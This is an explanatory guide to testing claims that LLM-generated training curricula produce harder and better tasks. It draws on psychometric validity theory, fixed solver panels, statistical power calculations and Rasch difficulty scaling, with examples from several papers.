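# How to Check Claims That Automated Curricula Make Training Tasks Harder and Better

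## What automated curricula are and what is claimed for them

An automated curriculum is a procedure in which a language model writes, rewrites or selects training tasks for itself or another model. It usually runs in rounds. The model that produces the tasks is the generator, and any model that attempts them is a solver. Most current systems produce problems whose answers a program can check, such as math or coding problems, while earlier ones also produced open-ended requests like those people type into a chatbot. Developers of these systems often report that the new tasks are harder and better than the old ones.

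### How models learn from tasks, and how models judge them

In supervised fine-tuning, developers give a model tasks paired with answers written by people or by a stronger model. Training makes the model more likely to produce those answers, so it learns by imitation and learns as much from the answers as from the tasks.

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers needs only tasks with reference answers. The model writes its own reasoning, a program compares the final answer with the reference, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

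A judge is a language model used to rate or compare tasks or answers, for instance by scoring a question's difficulty from 1 to 10. Judges are cheap and work where no program can do the marking, but they have biases, such as a tendency to score longer text higher. Ratings can also be used in training. In *Tool-R0* (2026), which teaches models to use software tools, the generator's reward adds a coherence rating, scored from 1 to 5 and rescaled to 0 to 1, to a difficulty term.

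### Why a fixed task set stops teaching

In this kind of reinforcement learning, the solver commonly attempts each task several times. Each attempt earns 1 if correct and 0 if not, and the training rule compares each reward with the average across the attempts. If six of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.75, so a correct attempt is 0.25 above it and a wrong one is 0.75 below, and training shifts the solver towards the correct ones. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the solver learns nothing from the task. For a task with solve rate p, the spread (standard deviation) of the rewards is √(p(1−p)), which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and about 0.22 at p = 0.95, so the training signal weakens well before the solver succeeds every time.

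This already affects large collections of training problems. *MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) pooled about 78,000 mathematics problems from open training sets and had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, attempt each one eight times. The model had mixed results on only 12.2% of the problems. It never solved 6.3% of them, and it solved the rest every time.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects training in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*. Training a small reasoning model on 2,147 problems that it solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts raised its average over five mathematics tests by 0.1 points. Training it on the same number of problems that it solved about half the time raised the average by 3.4 points, although these came from a different and harder collection, so difficulty was not the only thing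 that changed. The nearly solved problems still provided some training signal, however. When Kim and colleagues started the model partway through one of its own rare wrong attempts, training on those problems raised the average by 3.9 points.

Developers therefore have reason to want new tasks, but a generator may not supply useful ones. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) observe that naive generation tends to produce tasks that are trivial, impossible or ill-posed. They counted a task as useful if the target solver succeeded in one to three of eight attempts. Before any special training, 10.1% of their generator's coding tasks met that standard for one small solver and 5.3% for a larger one.

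### Rewriting seed prompts

One of the two main designs asks a model to make existing prompts, called seeds, more complex. The historical example is Evol-Instruct, the method used to create training data for the chatbot *WizardLM* (2023). Its developers started with the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca, a Stanford dataset that a language model had expanded from 175 human-written seeds. They used a model because complex instructions are slow and expensive for people to write, and the instructions people do write tend to be fairly easy.

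In each round, the procedure picks one of six operations at random for each instruction. Five deepen the instruction by adding a constraint, increasing the question's breadth or depth, replacing general concepts with specific ones, requiring more reasoning steps, or attaching input such as code or a table. For these five, the procedure prompts ChatGPT to make the instruction "a bit harder to handle" for well-known AI systems while keeping it reasonable for humans, and most of the prompts limit the addition to 10 to 20 words. The sixth operation writes a new and rarer prompt in the same domain, with similar length and difficulty. ChatGPT then answers the new instruction. Four rounds produced 250,000 instructions with answers for supervised fine-tuning.

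A filter removes failed rewrites. It drops an instruction if ChatGPT considers it equivalent to the old one, if it copies phrases from the rewriting prompt, or if the answer consists only of punctuation and stop words. It also drops an instruction if the answer is under 80 words and contains "sorry", on the assumption that ChatGPT struggled with it. This last rule catches many defective prompts, but it can also discard prompts that were too hard for ChatGPT, which a search for harder tasks is meant to find.

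*Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024), a later attempt to automate the design of the rewriting method, lists failures that need other rules: rewrites that add no complexity, leave out needed qualifications or lose key information from the original. Such failures are more likely when a task has several connected parts. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) rewrites tasks for agents that work in a computer terminal. Each task has an instruction, files, a solution, tests and a software environment. Changing only the instruction can make a task impossible to grade, so the method rewrites and verifies all the parts together. It can also make a task easier or merely different, depending on the current agent.

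### The generator–solver loop

The other main design needs no seed prompts written by people. It rewards the generator according to how a solver fares on its tasks. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use one model in both roles, on small programming puzzles:

1. The model, acting as generator, sees a few of its earlier tasks and writes a new one, for example a program and an input.
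2. Python runs the program. If it runs properly, its output becomes the reference answer.
3. The same model, acting as solver, attempts the task several times, and Python checks each answer.
4. The generator earns nothing if the solve rate is 0 or 1. Otherwise it earns 1 minus the solve rate.
5. The solver earns a reward for each correct answer, training updates the model in both roles, and the loop starts again.

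With eight attempts, the generator's reward is 0.75 for a task the solver gets right twice and 0.125 for one it gets right seven times. The largest reward, 0.875, goes to a task solved only once, and a task never solved gets no reward. The rule therefore gives the generator an incentive to produce tasks the solver can barely do, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

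In *Absolute Zero* the reference answer comes from running code, which protects it from the model's mistakes. Other systems lack that protection. R-Zero, for example, uses the solver's own majority vote as the reference. *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* (2026) notes that the design also has no fixed scale of difficulty, because the solver and the target move together. A solve rate that stays at 50% over five rounds could mean that the tasks grew harder as the solver improved, or equally that neither changed.

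### The original evidence for Evol-Instruct

*WizardLM* supported Evol-Instruct with difficulty ratings and comparisons of trained models. ChatGPT gave each instruction a single score from 1 to 10 for "difficulty and complexity". It had also written the instructions, after being prompted to make them more complex. The conference version of the paper (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) added a check in which GPT-4 and five human annotators also rated a sample of 600 instructions. ShareGPT, in the last column, is a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share.

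| Rater | Alpaca seeds | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.00 | 5.48 | 6.35 | 6.84 | 7.08 | 4.63 |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 4.68 | 4.90 | 5.37 | 5.54 | 4.31 |
| Humans | 3.15 | 5.51 | 5.86 | 6.49 | 6.82 | 4.55 |

All the raters rated the instructions harder in every round, and for each rater the first rewrite accounts for 60 to 70% of the total rise. Their agreement is evidence that the instructions came to look harder. But nobody had to solve anything, and the instructions also tended to grow longer by design.

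The 2023 preprint compared WizardLM with Vicuna, a chatbot trained on 70,000 ShareGPT conversations. WizardLM's developers trained the same base model, Meta's LLaMA 7B, on 70,000 evolved instructions. Ten annotators ranked answers from WizardLM, Vicuna, Alpaca and ChatGPT without knowing which model had produced each answer. WizardLM's win rate was 12.4 points higher than Vicuna's on a test set assembled by WizardLM's own developers, and 3.8 points higher on the test set made by Vicuna's developers.

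The gap matters because the claim was that evolved instructions are superior to human-created ones in general. The developers' own test set held 218 instructions covering 29 skills, collected from real users online and balanced to include more difficult requests. Vicuna's set had 80 instructions covering 9 skills, and most were easy. Training on complex prompts may help mainly with complex prompts, which would be a narrower but still useful result. Or the developers may have chosen to test skills that their data happened to teach. The gap could also be due to chance. If each instruction counts once and 70% of comparisons have a winner, the standard error of the lead is about 5.6 points on the developers' set and 9.3 on Vicuna's. The 12.4-point lead on the developers' set is then distinguishable from zero, but the 3.8-point lead on Vicuna's is not, and the difference between the leads is smaller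 than its own standard error of about 11 points.

Human and GPT-4 judgments also differed on the hardest instructions, those with a difficulty label of 8 or more. Human annotators preferred WizardLM to ChatGPT by 42.9% to 35.0%, while GPT-4 rated ChatGPT higher. The developers attribute this partly to a human preference for tidy formatting.

Xu and colleagues later switched to a 13-billion-parameter model and added standard benchmarks, where WizardLM averaged 58.96 against Vicuna's 54.60. They also trained separate models on about 52,000 instructions from each round, and the average score rose over the rounds. Because the amount of data hardly varied, this is the strongest evidence in either version that the later instructions train better. It does not show that difficulty was the cause, because ChatGPT wrote new answers in every round and the models also learned to imitate those answers.

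### Four claims that run together

"Harder and better" can mean that the tasks look harder, that solvers fail them more often, that they are better made, or that training on them gives a better model. Papers easily switch between these meanings, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Difficulty ratings, whether from people or judges, measure how hard tasks look. In *CodeEvo* (2025), five people with programming experience rated the perceived difficulty of coding instructions from 1 to 5. They rated CodeEvo's highest, at about 3.5, and found that Evol-Instruct did not consistently raise difficulty. These ratings don't show how often a solver would fail. In the *WizardLM* preprint, a request to compare ethical theories is labeled 8 for difficulty, and a right-triangle problem with most of the solution already written out is labeled 4. Alpaca got the triangle problem wrong, giving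 the legs as 1 and −1. The ethics request has no reference answer, so it has no solve rate unless a person or judge decides what counts as success.

A solver can fail a task for reasons other than the difficulty of the underlying computation. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) had a model reword algorithm problems to defeat a panel of four fixed solvers. Automatic checks kept each problem's correct answer and complexity class (roughly, whether a fast algorithm is known) the same. Across twelve tested models, accuracy fell by 29.6 points on problems with fast algorithms and by 19.5 points on those without. The rewording exposed a real weakness, since a capable solver should recognize a problem when only its story changes, but it did not move the problems into a harder complexity class.

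A higher failure rate also doesn't mean that the tasks are well made, because defects cause failures too. Another example in the *WizardLM* preprint, labelled 6, is a question about which two cakes a customer should buy with $20 and a limit of 600 calories. Both chocolate with strawberry and vanilla with strawberry fit these limits. A marking scheme that accepts only one of these pairs would count some correctly reasoned answers as failures.

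Well-made tasks may still teach nothing. *Socratic-SWE* (2026), which generates software-repair tasks, checks that each one runs and can be solved, but states that passing these checks does not make a task useful. It rewards its generator separately, according to whether training on the task would push the solver in the same direction as training on a set of trusted tasks. Kim and colleagues' nearly solved problems added only 0.1 points, though nothing suggests that the problems were badly made.

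Generated tasks of suitable difficulty can still be less useful for training than the problems they were based on. Lu and colleagues asked a strong model for variations on seed problems and kept only those that the solver sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Training on these variations gave an average of 63.9, compared with 65.3 for the same amount of training on the seeds. A more elaborate method, which broke each seed into subproblems and built new problems from them, reached 69.2 from the same seeds. Lu and colleagues attribute the first method's poor result partly to shallow variations, which a solve rate cannot detect.

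Conversely, a better model does not show that the tasks improved. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems it had solved in eight out of eight attempts. Ordinary training raised its average score over eight tests from 35.76 to 38.74. With the same problems, the average reached 41.22 when they had the model write deliberately wrong solutions and mixed these into the groups of attempts. Rephrasing the problems instead gave 37.35, which is lower than the result of ordinary training on the original problems.

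## Turning "harder" and "better" into claims that can fail

"Harder and better" can mean several things, so before developers see data to test the claim, they need to specify who the tasks are harder for, by what measure, compared with which tasks, by how much, and what outcome they are better for.

### Writing the claim down

Many automated curricula measure difficulty by how the solver in training performs, but this scale changes as the solver learns. *D²Evo* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a question's difficulty as the percentage of attempts that the current solver gets wrong. Each iteration selects real mathematics problems from a middle band of difficulty, and the paper describes the selection as shifting towards harder problems as the solver improves. That may well be true, but testing it would require a solver that stays the same, such as the starting model. On generated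 questions, an attempt counts as correct if it matches the solver's own majority vote, so the measure captures how consistent the solver is, which may differ from how often it is right.

The claim also has to specify which statistic of difficulty rose. In *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification* (2026), a generator called Alice writes tasks for a solver called Bob, and the average difficulty score rises over the rounds. For one of the two task types, however, the median score is 0 in every round, and the average rises because Alice occasionally writes a much harder task. For that type, "the tasks became harder" describes the average but not the typical task.

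The choice of comparison tasks can create a difference by itself. If developers discard new tasks that a solver always gets right but keep old tasks that it always gets right, the new set will look harder even if the generator did not write harder tasks.

A claim that settles all five points might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| What to settle | Example |
|---|---|
| Harder for whom | Six named solvers that stay unchanged throughout (a fixed solver panel) |
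| By what measure | Average solve rate over eight attempts per task |
| Compared with which tasks | 400 tasks from round 4 against 400 seed tasks, both drawn at random after the same filters |
| By how much | At least 5 percentage points lower |
| Better for what outcome | Training on round-4 tasks raises the score on a named outside test by at least 2 points more than the same training on seed tasks |

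The 5-point minimum allows the claim to fail. Without it, developers could present any fall in the solve rate as support. Suppose solve rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.35. With 400 tasks in each set, the standard error of the difference is 0.35 × √(2/400), or about 2.5 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 4.9 points. If the solve rate falls by 12 points, the interval runs from roughly 7 to 17, and the data support the claim. If the solve rate rises by 1 point, the largest fall inside the interval is about 4 points, which is below the minimum, so the data refute the claim. A fall of 2 points is inconclusive because the interval includes both a small rise and a fall of nearly 7 points, so the study needs more tasks.

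Some teams already make such decisions in advance. *Question Begets Question* (2026), an automated curriculum for competition mathematics, fixes the number of rounds beforehand and never uses held-out performance for selection or stopping. A developer who instead reports the round with the best test score has selected partly for luck. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that score essays, preregistered its plan and treats the validity of the scores separately from their stability.

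This is far from standard practice in related work. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts. Most of the benchmark papers (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, although nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

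### Construct validity

Solve rates are enough to check a claim that six named solvers fail more often. But "harder" in papers usually means something more general, such as that the tasks demand more reasoning, and no single measurement is an accepted standard for that. Psychologists have long faced the same problem with attributes like anxiety and intelligence. They call such an attribute a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the construct it is said to measure.

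Cronbach and Meehl (1955) give the classic account in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if the test is only used to predict sweating. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, it might instead measure something else, such as academic ambition. The researcher then has to work out what else each interpretation predicts. The other results in the example fit anxiety but not ambition, because scores also correlate with a separate anxiety scale and with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or career aims.

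Cronbach and Meehl call the set of linked predictions a nomological network. One for task difficulty might include the predictions that weaker solvers fail more often than stronger ones, that people make more mistakes on harder tasks, that correct solutions to harder tasks need more steps, and that rewording a task without changing the problem doesn't change its difficulty. A difficulty score gains support as more of these predictions hold, especially when they concern very different kinds of observation.

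In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick argues that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. A 1-to-10 rating could be valid as a measure of how hard a task looks but invalid as a measure of how often solvers will fail it. Messick describes two general threats to validity. A measure can be too narrow, as when a difficulty score counts reasoning steps but ignores the need for obscure knowledge. It can also be affected by something irrelevant, as when a test of subject knowledge requires so much reading that poor readers fail it.

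Generated tasks can easily contain irrelevant difficulty of this second sort. Strict output formats are one source. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks required specific formats, which can in themselves be hard for models to produce. What counts as irrelevant depends on the claim. A long, confusing story around a simple sum is a distraction if the claim is about mathematics, but part of the task if the claim is about finding the relevant facts in messy text.

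Using a language model as the scorer makes the evidence harder to gather. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024) argue in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* that exam scores from generative AI need more extensive validity evidence than scores from older software. The older software combined features that experts had designed to match the scoring guide, but it is hard to explain how a large language model arrived at a score.

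### Convergent and discriminant evidence

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) distinguishes convergent evidence, which is agreement between independent methods of measuring the same property, from discriminant evidence, which shows that a score does not merely track a different property. It defines reliability as agreement between methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between methods that are as different as possible.

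One of their cases, from 1934, shows what can go wrong without both. Schoolchildren rated each other's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. Ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, but ratings and test scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. The ratings apparently reflected a general impression of each child much more than four separate traits.

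*GRADS* (2026) used code to measure the depth of reasoning in each of 335 generated tasks and had an AI agent attempt them. The agent scored lower on deeper tasks, with a correlation of −0.45 between depth and score. Counting steps in a task's structure and watching an agent attempt it are different methods, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two judges. But depth also correlated with task size and another structural measure at about 0.6 to 0.85, so the result does not show whether the lower scores reflect depth or size. The result also comes from one agent that attempted each task once.

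Other work checks for this confusion directly. *Know What You Don't Know* (2026) generates tasks for agents that use software tools and identifies features associated with failure, such as how many times a task requires the agent to read data. Tasks with more reads might be harder only because they take more tool calls overall. The two counts were moderately associated, but the number of reads still gave some information about failure after accounting for total calls. *Imag-Eval* (2026), which tests image generators, instead compares prompts of similar length (50 to 77 tokens) across difficulty levels. Among these prompts, the complexity of what the model was asked to combine predicted accuracy better than length did.

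A difficulty score may have some relation to length. Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy (2026), in *Too long; didn't solve*, had five models attempt 607 expert-written mathematics problems five times each. The average failure rate had a correlation of 0.28 with the length of the problem and 0.32 with the length of its written solution. The true relationship could be somewhat stronger, because the problem writers kept only problems that strong models had already failed to solve, and a narrow range of difficulty tends to weaken correlations. Even so, length was a poor substitute for difficulty on these problems.

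### A worked example

Campbell and Fiske arrange both kinds of evidence in a multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations between several properties, each measured in several ways. The small example below covers difficulty and length. A judge rates both, and the independent measures are a fixed solver panel's failure rate for difficulty and a word count for length. All the numbers are invented. Those in parentheses are reliabilities, meaning how well a measure's results agree when it is repeated.

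| | Difficulty (judge) | Length (judge) | Difficulty (panel failure rate) | Length (word count) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Difficulty (judge)** | (0.97) | | | |
| **Length (judge)** | 0.85 | (0.98) | | |
| **Difficulty (panel failure rate)** | 0.35 | 0.28 | (0.90) | |
| **Length (word count)** | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.30 | (1.00) |

The judge's difficulty rating correlates 0.35 with the panel's failure rate. This is the convergent evidence, which Campbell and Fiske say should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. A paper that reported only this correlation could present it as modest support.

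However, the judge's difficulty ratings fail two comparisons in the rest of the table. Two measures of difficulty should correlate more strongly with each other than a measure of difficulty does with a measure of length. But the judge's difficulty rating correlates 0.82 with word count, more than twice its correlation with failure. Its correlation with failure is also lower than the correlation between the judge's own ratings of difficulty and length, which is 0.85.

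Campbell and Fiske add that the properties should be related in a similar way whichever method measures them. Testing this properly requires at least three properties, but the comparison is still informative with two. Difficulty and length correlate weakly (0.30) when measured by the independent methods, but the judge's ratings barely distinguish them (0.85). If a judge did track difficulty, its difficulty ratings might correlate at 0.70 with panel failure and at about 0.30 with word count.

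Nothing in the parentheses gives warning of the problem. The judge's difficulty rating has a reliability of 0.97, higher than that of the panel.

### When judges agree: the decision-scenario study

A real study shows a similar combination of high agreement and dependence on length. In *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models*, Doleh, Somers and Chinnam (2026) had models write business scenarios that were meant to be simple, moderate or complex. The scenarios were for research on decision-making, not for training, but the claim that a generator can produce tasks of controlled difficulty is much the same.

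The study scored complexity in two ways. A formula scored each of 4,238 scenarios on features such as the number of distinct steps, pieces of information and possible paths. Five language models, each from a different developer, also rated complexity. On the 44 scenarios for which all five returned usable ratings, the models agreed almost perfectly. The intraclass correlation, where 1 means identical scores, was 0.997 for the average of the five models and about 0.986 for a single model.

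The formula's score correlated 0.91 with word count, so length alone accounts for about 83% of its variation. Complex scenarios were longer by design, but this explains little of the relationship, because the correlation was still 0.86 after controlling for the intended level and 0.88 among the complex scenarios alone. The 0.997 and 0.91 figures come from different scorers, so the study does not show that the judges' ratings correlated with length as strongly as the formula's scores did.

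Doleh and colleagues report the length result and call it a "scope boundary" of their instrument. They argue that part of it follows from the definitions, since a scenario with many steps and paths takes more words to describe than a trivial one. They accept that this does not remove the concern and that the score does not cleanly separate complexity from length. They base the instrument's value on the judges' agreement and on how well the scores separate the three intended levels.

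Both pieces of evidence are weaker than they look. The software had already rejected scenarios that met too few of the requirements for their intended level or whose scores fell two levels away from it, which builds some of the separation into the data. High agreement doesn't show that the judges measured the right thing, because five judges who all counted words would also agree almost perfectly. The judges came from different developers, but they all used the same method, reading the scenario and rating it, so their agreement is close to what Campbell and Fiske call reliability. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) relies mainly on human ratings for a related reason, which is that language-model judges may share biases with the models they rate.

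Agreement statistics also depend on how much the items differ. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated a judge with a constant error rate of 4.72% and varied only how much the answers it marked differed in quality. A standard reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. The intraclass correlation, a different statistic, also rises when the items differ more, and scenarios written to be simple, moderate or complex differ a great deal.

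A judge can be stable and still miss what it is supposed to measure. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. When an edit changed only the wording or layout, the judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time. When an edit made the claim go further, according to human annotators, the judges changed their verdict only 31.9% of the time. A similar test for difficulty would add a necessary reasoning step to a task without adding words, then check whether the rating rises.

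The decision-scenario study has no human error rates or solver failure rates, which could settle how to read its length result. The matrix would therefore have an entry for complexity against length but none for complexity against an independent measure of difficulty. The longer scenarios may have been harder, or the generators may have padded them. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) found that models asked for more complex explanations generally wrote longer ones, even in cases where the amount of jargon and information fell.

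### Rival explanations and what each predicts

A rise in difficulty ratings or a fall in one solver's success has at least five possible explanations. Before collecting data, a tester can write down what each explanation predicts for each kind of evidence. The table gives these predictions for new tasks compared with old ones.

| Explanation | Judge ratings | Panel solve rates | Strong solvers | Human error rates | Held-out gains |
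|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real difficulty** | Rise | Fall for most solvers | Solve fewer tasks, but still more than weaker solvers do | Rise, and experts accept the reference answers | Possible, if the solver in training sometimes succeeds |
| **Surface features** | Rise | Little change, or a fall that disappears when someone restates the tasks plainly | Little change | Little change, though people may take longer | No more than from the old tasks |
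| **Broken tasks** | Rise or stay level | Fall for nearly all solvers | Fail about as often as weaker solvers, and often agree on an answer other than the reference | Rise, and experts dispute the question or the reference answer | None, or a loss |
| **Weakness of one solver** | Little change | Fall for that solver and perhaps closely related ones | Little change, unless they share the weakness | Little change | Mostly limited to solvers with that weakness |
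| **Changed judge** | Rise, even for old tasks that the judge scores again | No change | No change | No change | No more than from the old tasks |

Judge ratings are the least useful for telling these explanations apart, because they can rise under four of the five. A drop in panel solve rates is evidence against a changed judge and, usually, against surface features, but solve rates also drop when tasks are broken. Strong solvers and human experts help most in telling broken tasks from hard ones. All these predictions assume that the measurements have room to change. If a strong solver gets every old and new task right, its results don't show which are harder.

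A change of wording can also lower solve rates, as it did for Sayeedi and colleagues' reworded algorithm problems. Comparing tasks of similar length might not detect this, and it can remove real differences in difficulty when harder problems need more words. A more direct test is to restate the new tasks plainly and run the solvers again.

More than one explanation can hold at once. Suppose solvers succeed on 60% of sound tasks and never on broken ones, and the share of broken tasks is 8 percentage points higher in the new set than in the old one. The defects alone would lower the solve rate by 0.08 × 60 = 4.8 points, nearly the example claim's 5-point minimum, even if the sound tasks were no harder.

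For the example claim, these results would count as refutations:

- The interval for the fall in panel solve rate lies entirely below 5 points.
- The fall drops clearly below 5 points once auditors remove the broken tasks from both sets, or once someone restates the new tasks plainly.
- One solver accounts for nearly all of the fall. The tasks may still be harder for that solver, but the general claim fails.
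- The interval for the extra gain on the outside test lies entirely below 2 points. This refutes "better" and leaves "harder" untouched.

If human error rates stay level, they refute a claim about difficulty in general, but not a claim about only the six solvers, because different tasks can be hard for people and for models. Judge ratings that stay level refute neither "harder" nor "better" as the example defines them. If ratings rise while the panel, the strong solvers and people all do as well as before, the claim that the ratings measure difficulty fails.

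Developers who get one of these results can reasonably change the claim, for instance by limiting it to small solvers or to geometry. Cronbach and Meehl allow such revisions if the researcher tests the revised theory on new data. A team that finds its narrower claim by searching the first study's results therefore needs to test it on newly generated tasks.

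## Measuring difficulty with a fixed set of solvers

The direct way to test whether new tasks are harder is to give old and new tasks to a fixed solver panel, a set of solvers that does not change, and count the failures.

### The procedure

1. Choose several solvers from different model families and of different strengths. Leave out any model that wrote the tasks, filtered them or trained on them.
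2. Freeze everything that affects the answers: the model version, prompt, sampling temperature, token limit, time limit and tools.
3. Draw random samples of old and new tasks after applying the same filters to both. Mix them in random order, so that a software fault or an unannounced update to a hosted model affects both sets alike.
4. Run each solver several times on every task, and mark all the answers in the same way.
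5. Work out each task's solve rate for each solver, average over the tasks in each set, and subtract. Report the difference for every solver as well as the average.

A solver that helped filter the tasks will do badly on them partly because the developers kept the ones it failed. Freezing the model is also not enough when the tasks are for agents, because an upgrade to the scaffold, the software that handles searching, tool use and error recovery, can change solve rates between rounds. A measurement textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab treats the model and its scaffold together as the thing under test.

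### Why the solver in training cannot be the yardstick

Developers already record how often the solver being trained succeeds, so its solve rate is the easiest number to report. But this solver changes along with the tasks, and its success rate often determines the generator's reward. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tried a version of Absolute Zero in which the generator's reward peaks when the solver succeeds half the time. A generator that maximized this reward would keep the solve rate near 50% in every round, regardless of whether the tasks became harder.

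The starting model stays the same, but it is only one solver and usually comes from the same family as the generator, so its results can't show whether other models find the tasks harder.

### How many tasks the comparison needs

The unit of analysis is the task rather than the attempt. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions. More attempts at one task improve the estimate for that task but provide little information about the other tasks a generator might write.

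With one attempt per task, the standard error of the difference between two solve rates p₁ and p₂, on sets of n₁ and n₂ tasks, is

SE = √( p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂ )

The number of tasks needed in each set follows from this:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall of the stated size. For a fall from 50% to 40%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 tasks per set, with a standard error of 3.6 points. Detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many tasks. Free software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) does this calculation.

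Attempting each task several times reduces the number of tasks needed, up to a point. If x is a task's true solve rate and K is the number of attempts per task, the variance of the measured rate is Var(x) + E[x(1−x)]/K, and extra attempts shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, where true solve rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two terms are 1/12 and 1/(6K). Eight attempts per task would then cut the number of tasks needed from 385 to about 160, but no number of attempts would cut it below about 130.

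Counting repeated attempts at the same task as separate tasks makes a result look more certain than it is. Suppose a study has 50 tasks per set and eight attempts at each. If all 400 attempts per set are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference between two sets is about 3.5 points, and a 10-point fall looks decisive. If solve rates are spread as in Miller's example, the correct standard error is about 6.5 points, and the same fall is only about one and a half standard errors from zero.

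The invented claim in the previous section, a fall of at least 5 points on 400 tasks per set, also looks weak by this standard. The study would distinguish a true 5-point fall from zero only about half the time, because its standard error is 2.5 points. It would need about 770 tasks per set for 80% power.

If each new task is a rewrite of a particular seed, the analyst can calculate the difference in solve rate within each pair. When solve rates on seeds and rewrites correlate at 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference, so about half as many tasks are enough. However, tasks that share a seed or template are not independent, so they need a clustered standard error. Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one for a reading test with many questions per passage. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey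 and colleagues (2026) recommend mixed-effects models for AI benchmarks. These models can account for clustering and also estimate the difficulty of each item.

Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers less random, is a poor way to reduce noise. In Miller's true-or-false example, the model starts to always get right the questions it used to get right 60% of the time, and to always get wrong those it used to get right 40% of the time. This triples the variance between questions and can also change the average.

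### From solve rates to a scale of difficulty

A 10-point fall means different things for a solver that started at 95% and for one that started at 50%. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, deals with this by modeling each answer as the result of a person's ability and an item's difficulty. Its simplest form is the Rasch model:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

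Ability and difficulty are both measured in logits, where the logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1−p)). Under the model, the logit of the solve rate equals ability minus difficulty.

Suppose a frozen solver's success rate falls from 60% to 45%, or from 0.41 to −0.20 in logits. The solver's ability has not changed, so the tasks are harder by about 0.61 logits. The same shift would take a stronger solver from 90% to 83% and a weaker one from 20% to 12%. Falls of 7, 15 and 8 percentage points can therefore all reflect the same change in difficulty.

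If the solver had also improved by 0.61 logits, its rate would have stayed at 60%. Using the same solver on both sets keeps ability fixed, so the change in its rate reflects the change in difficulty. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) instead keeps difficulty fixed, using the same questions in two languages to measure the difference in ability.

The figure of 0.61 holds only if all the tasks in a set are equally difficult. In real sets difficulty varies, so the average solve rate changes less for a given shift in difficulty. If difficulties within each set had a standard deviation of 2 logits, the same fall in solve rate would need a shift of roughly 0.9 logits.

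A panel is also much better at comparing sets of tasks than at grading single tasks. *Representing Visual Evidence for Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) used Rasch difficulties from students' answers and dropped questions with fewer than 200 responses. The remaining estimates had an average standard error of 0.06 logits. Six solvers with eight attempts each give 48 responses per task, so the standard error is about 0.3 logits at best.

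### Common tasks, floors and ceilings

A long study may need to replace its panel, because companies retire models and newer ones make the old panel look weak. Having both panels attempt a set of common tasks can link their results. Suppose the old panel solved 60% of the seed tasks and 50% of the common tasks, and a new panel solves 70% of the common tasks and 60% of the round-4 tasks. The common tasks put the new panel 0.85 logits ahead, so the old panel would have solved only about 39% of the round-4 tasks. The round-4 tasks are therefore harder than the seed tasks, even though the raw solve rate is 60% for both.

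School testing has the same need. Smarter Balanced's *Chapter 2 Reliability, Precision, and Errors of Measurement*, from a US testing consortium, sets the aim that students of equal ability should get the same results regardless of which items they take. For language models, the main danger is leakage: if the newer solvers saw the common tasks in training, their advantage looks too large, which makes the new tasks look harder than they are.

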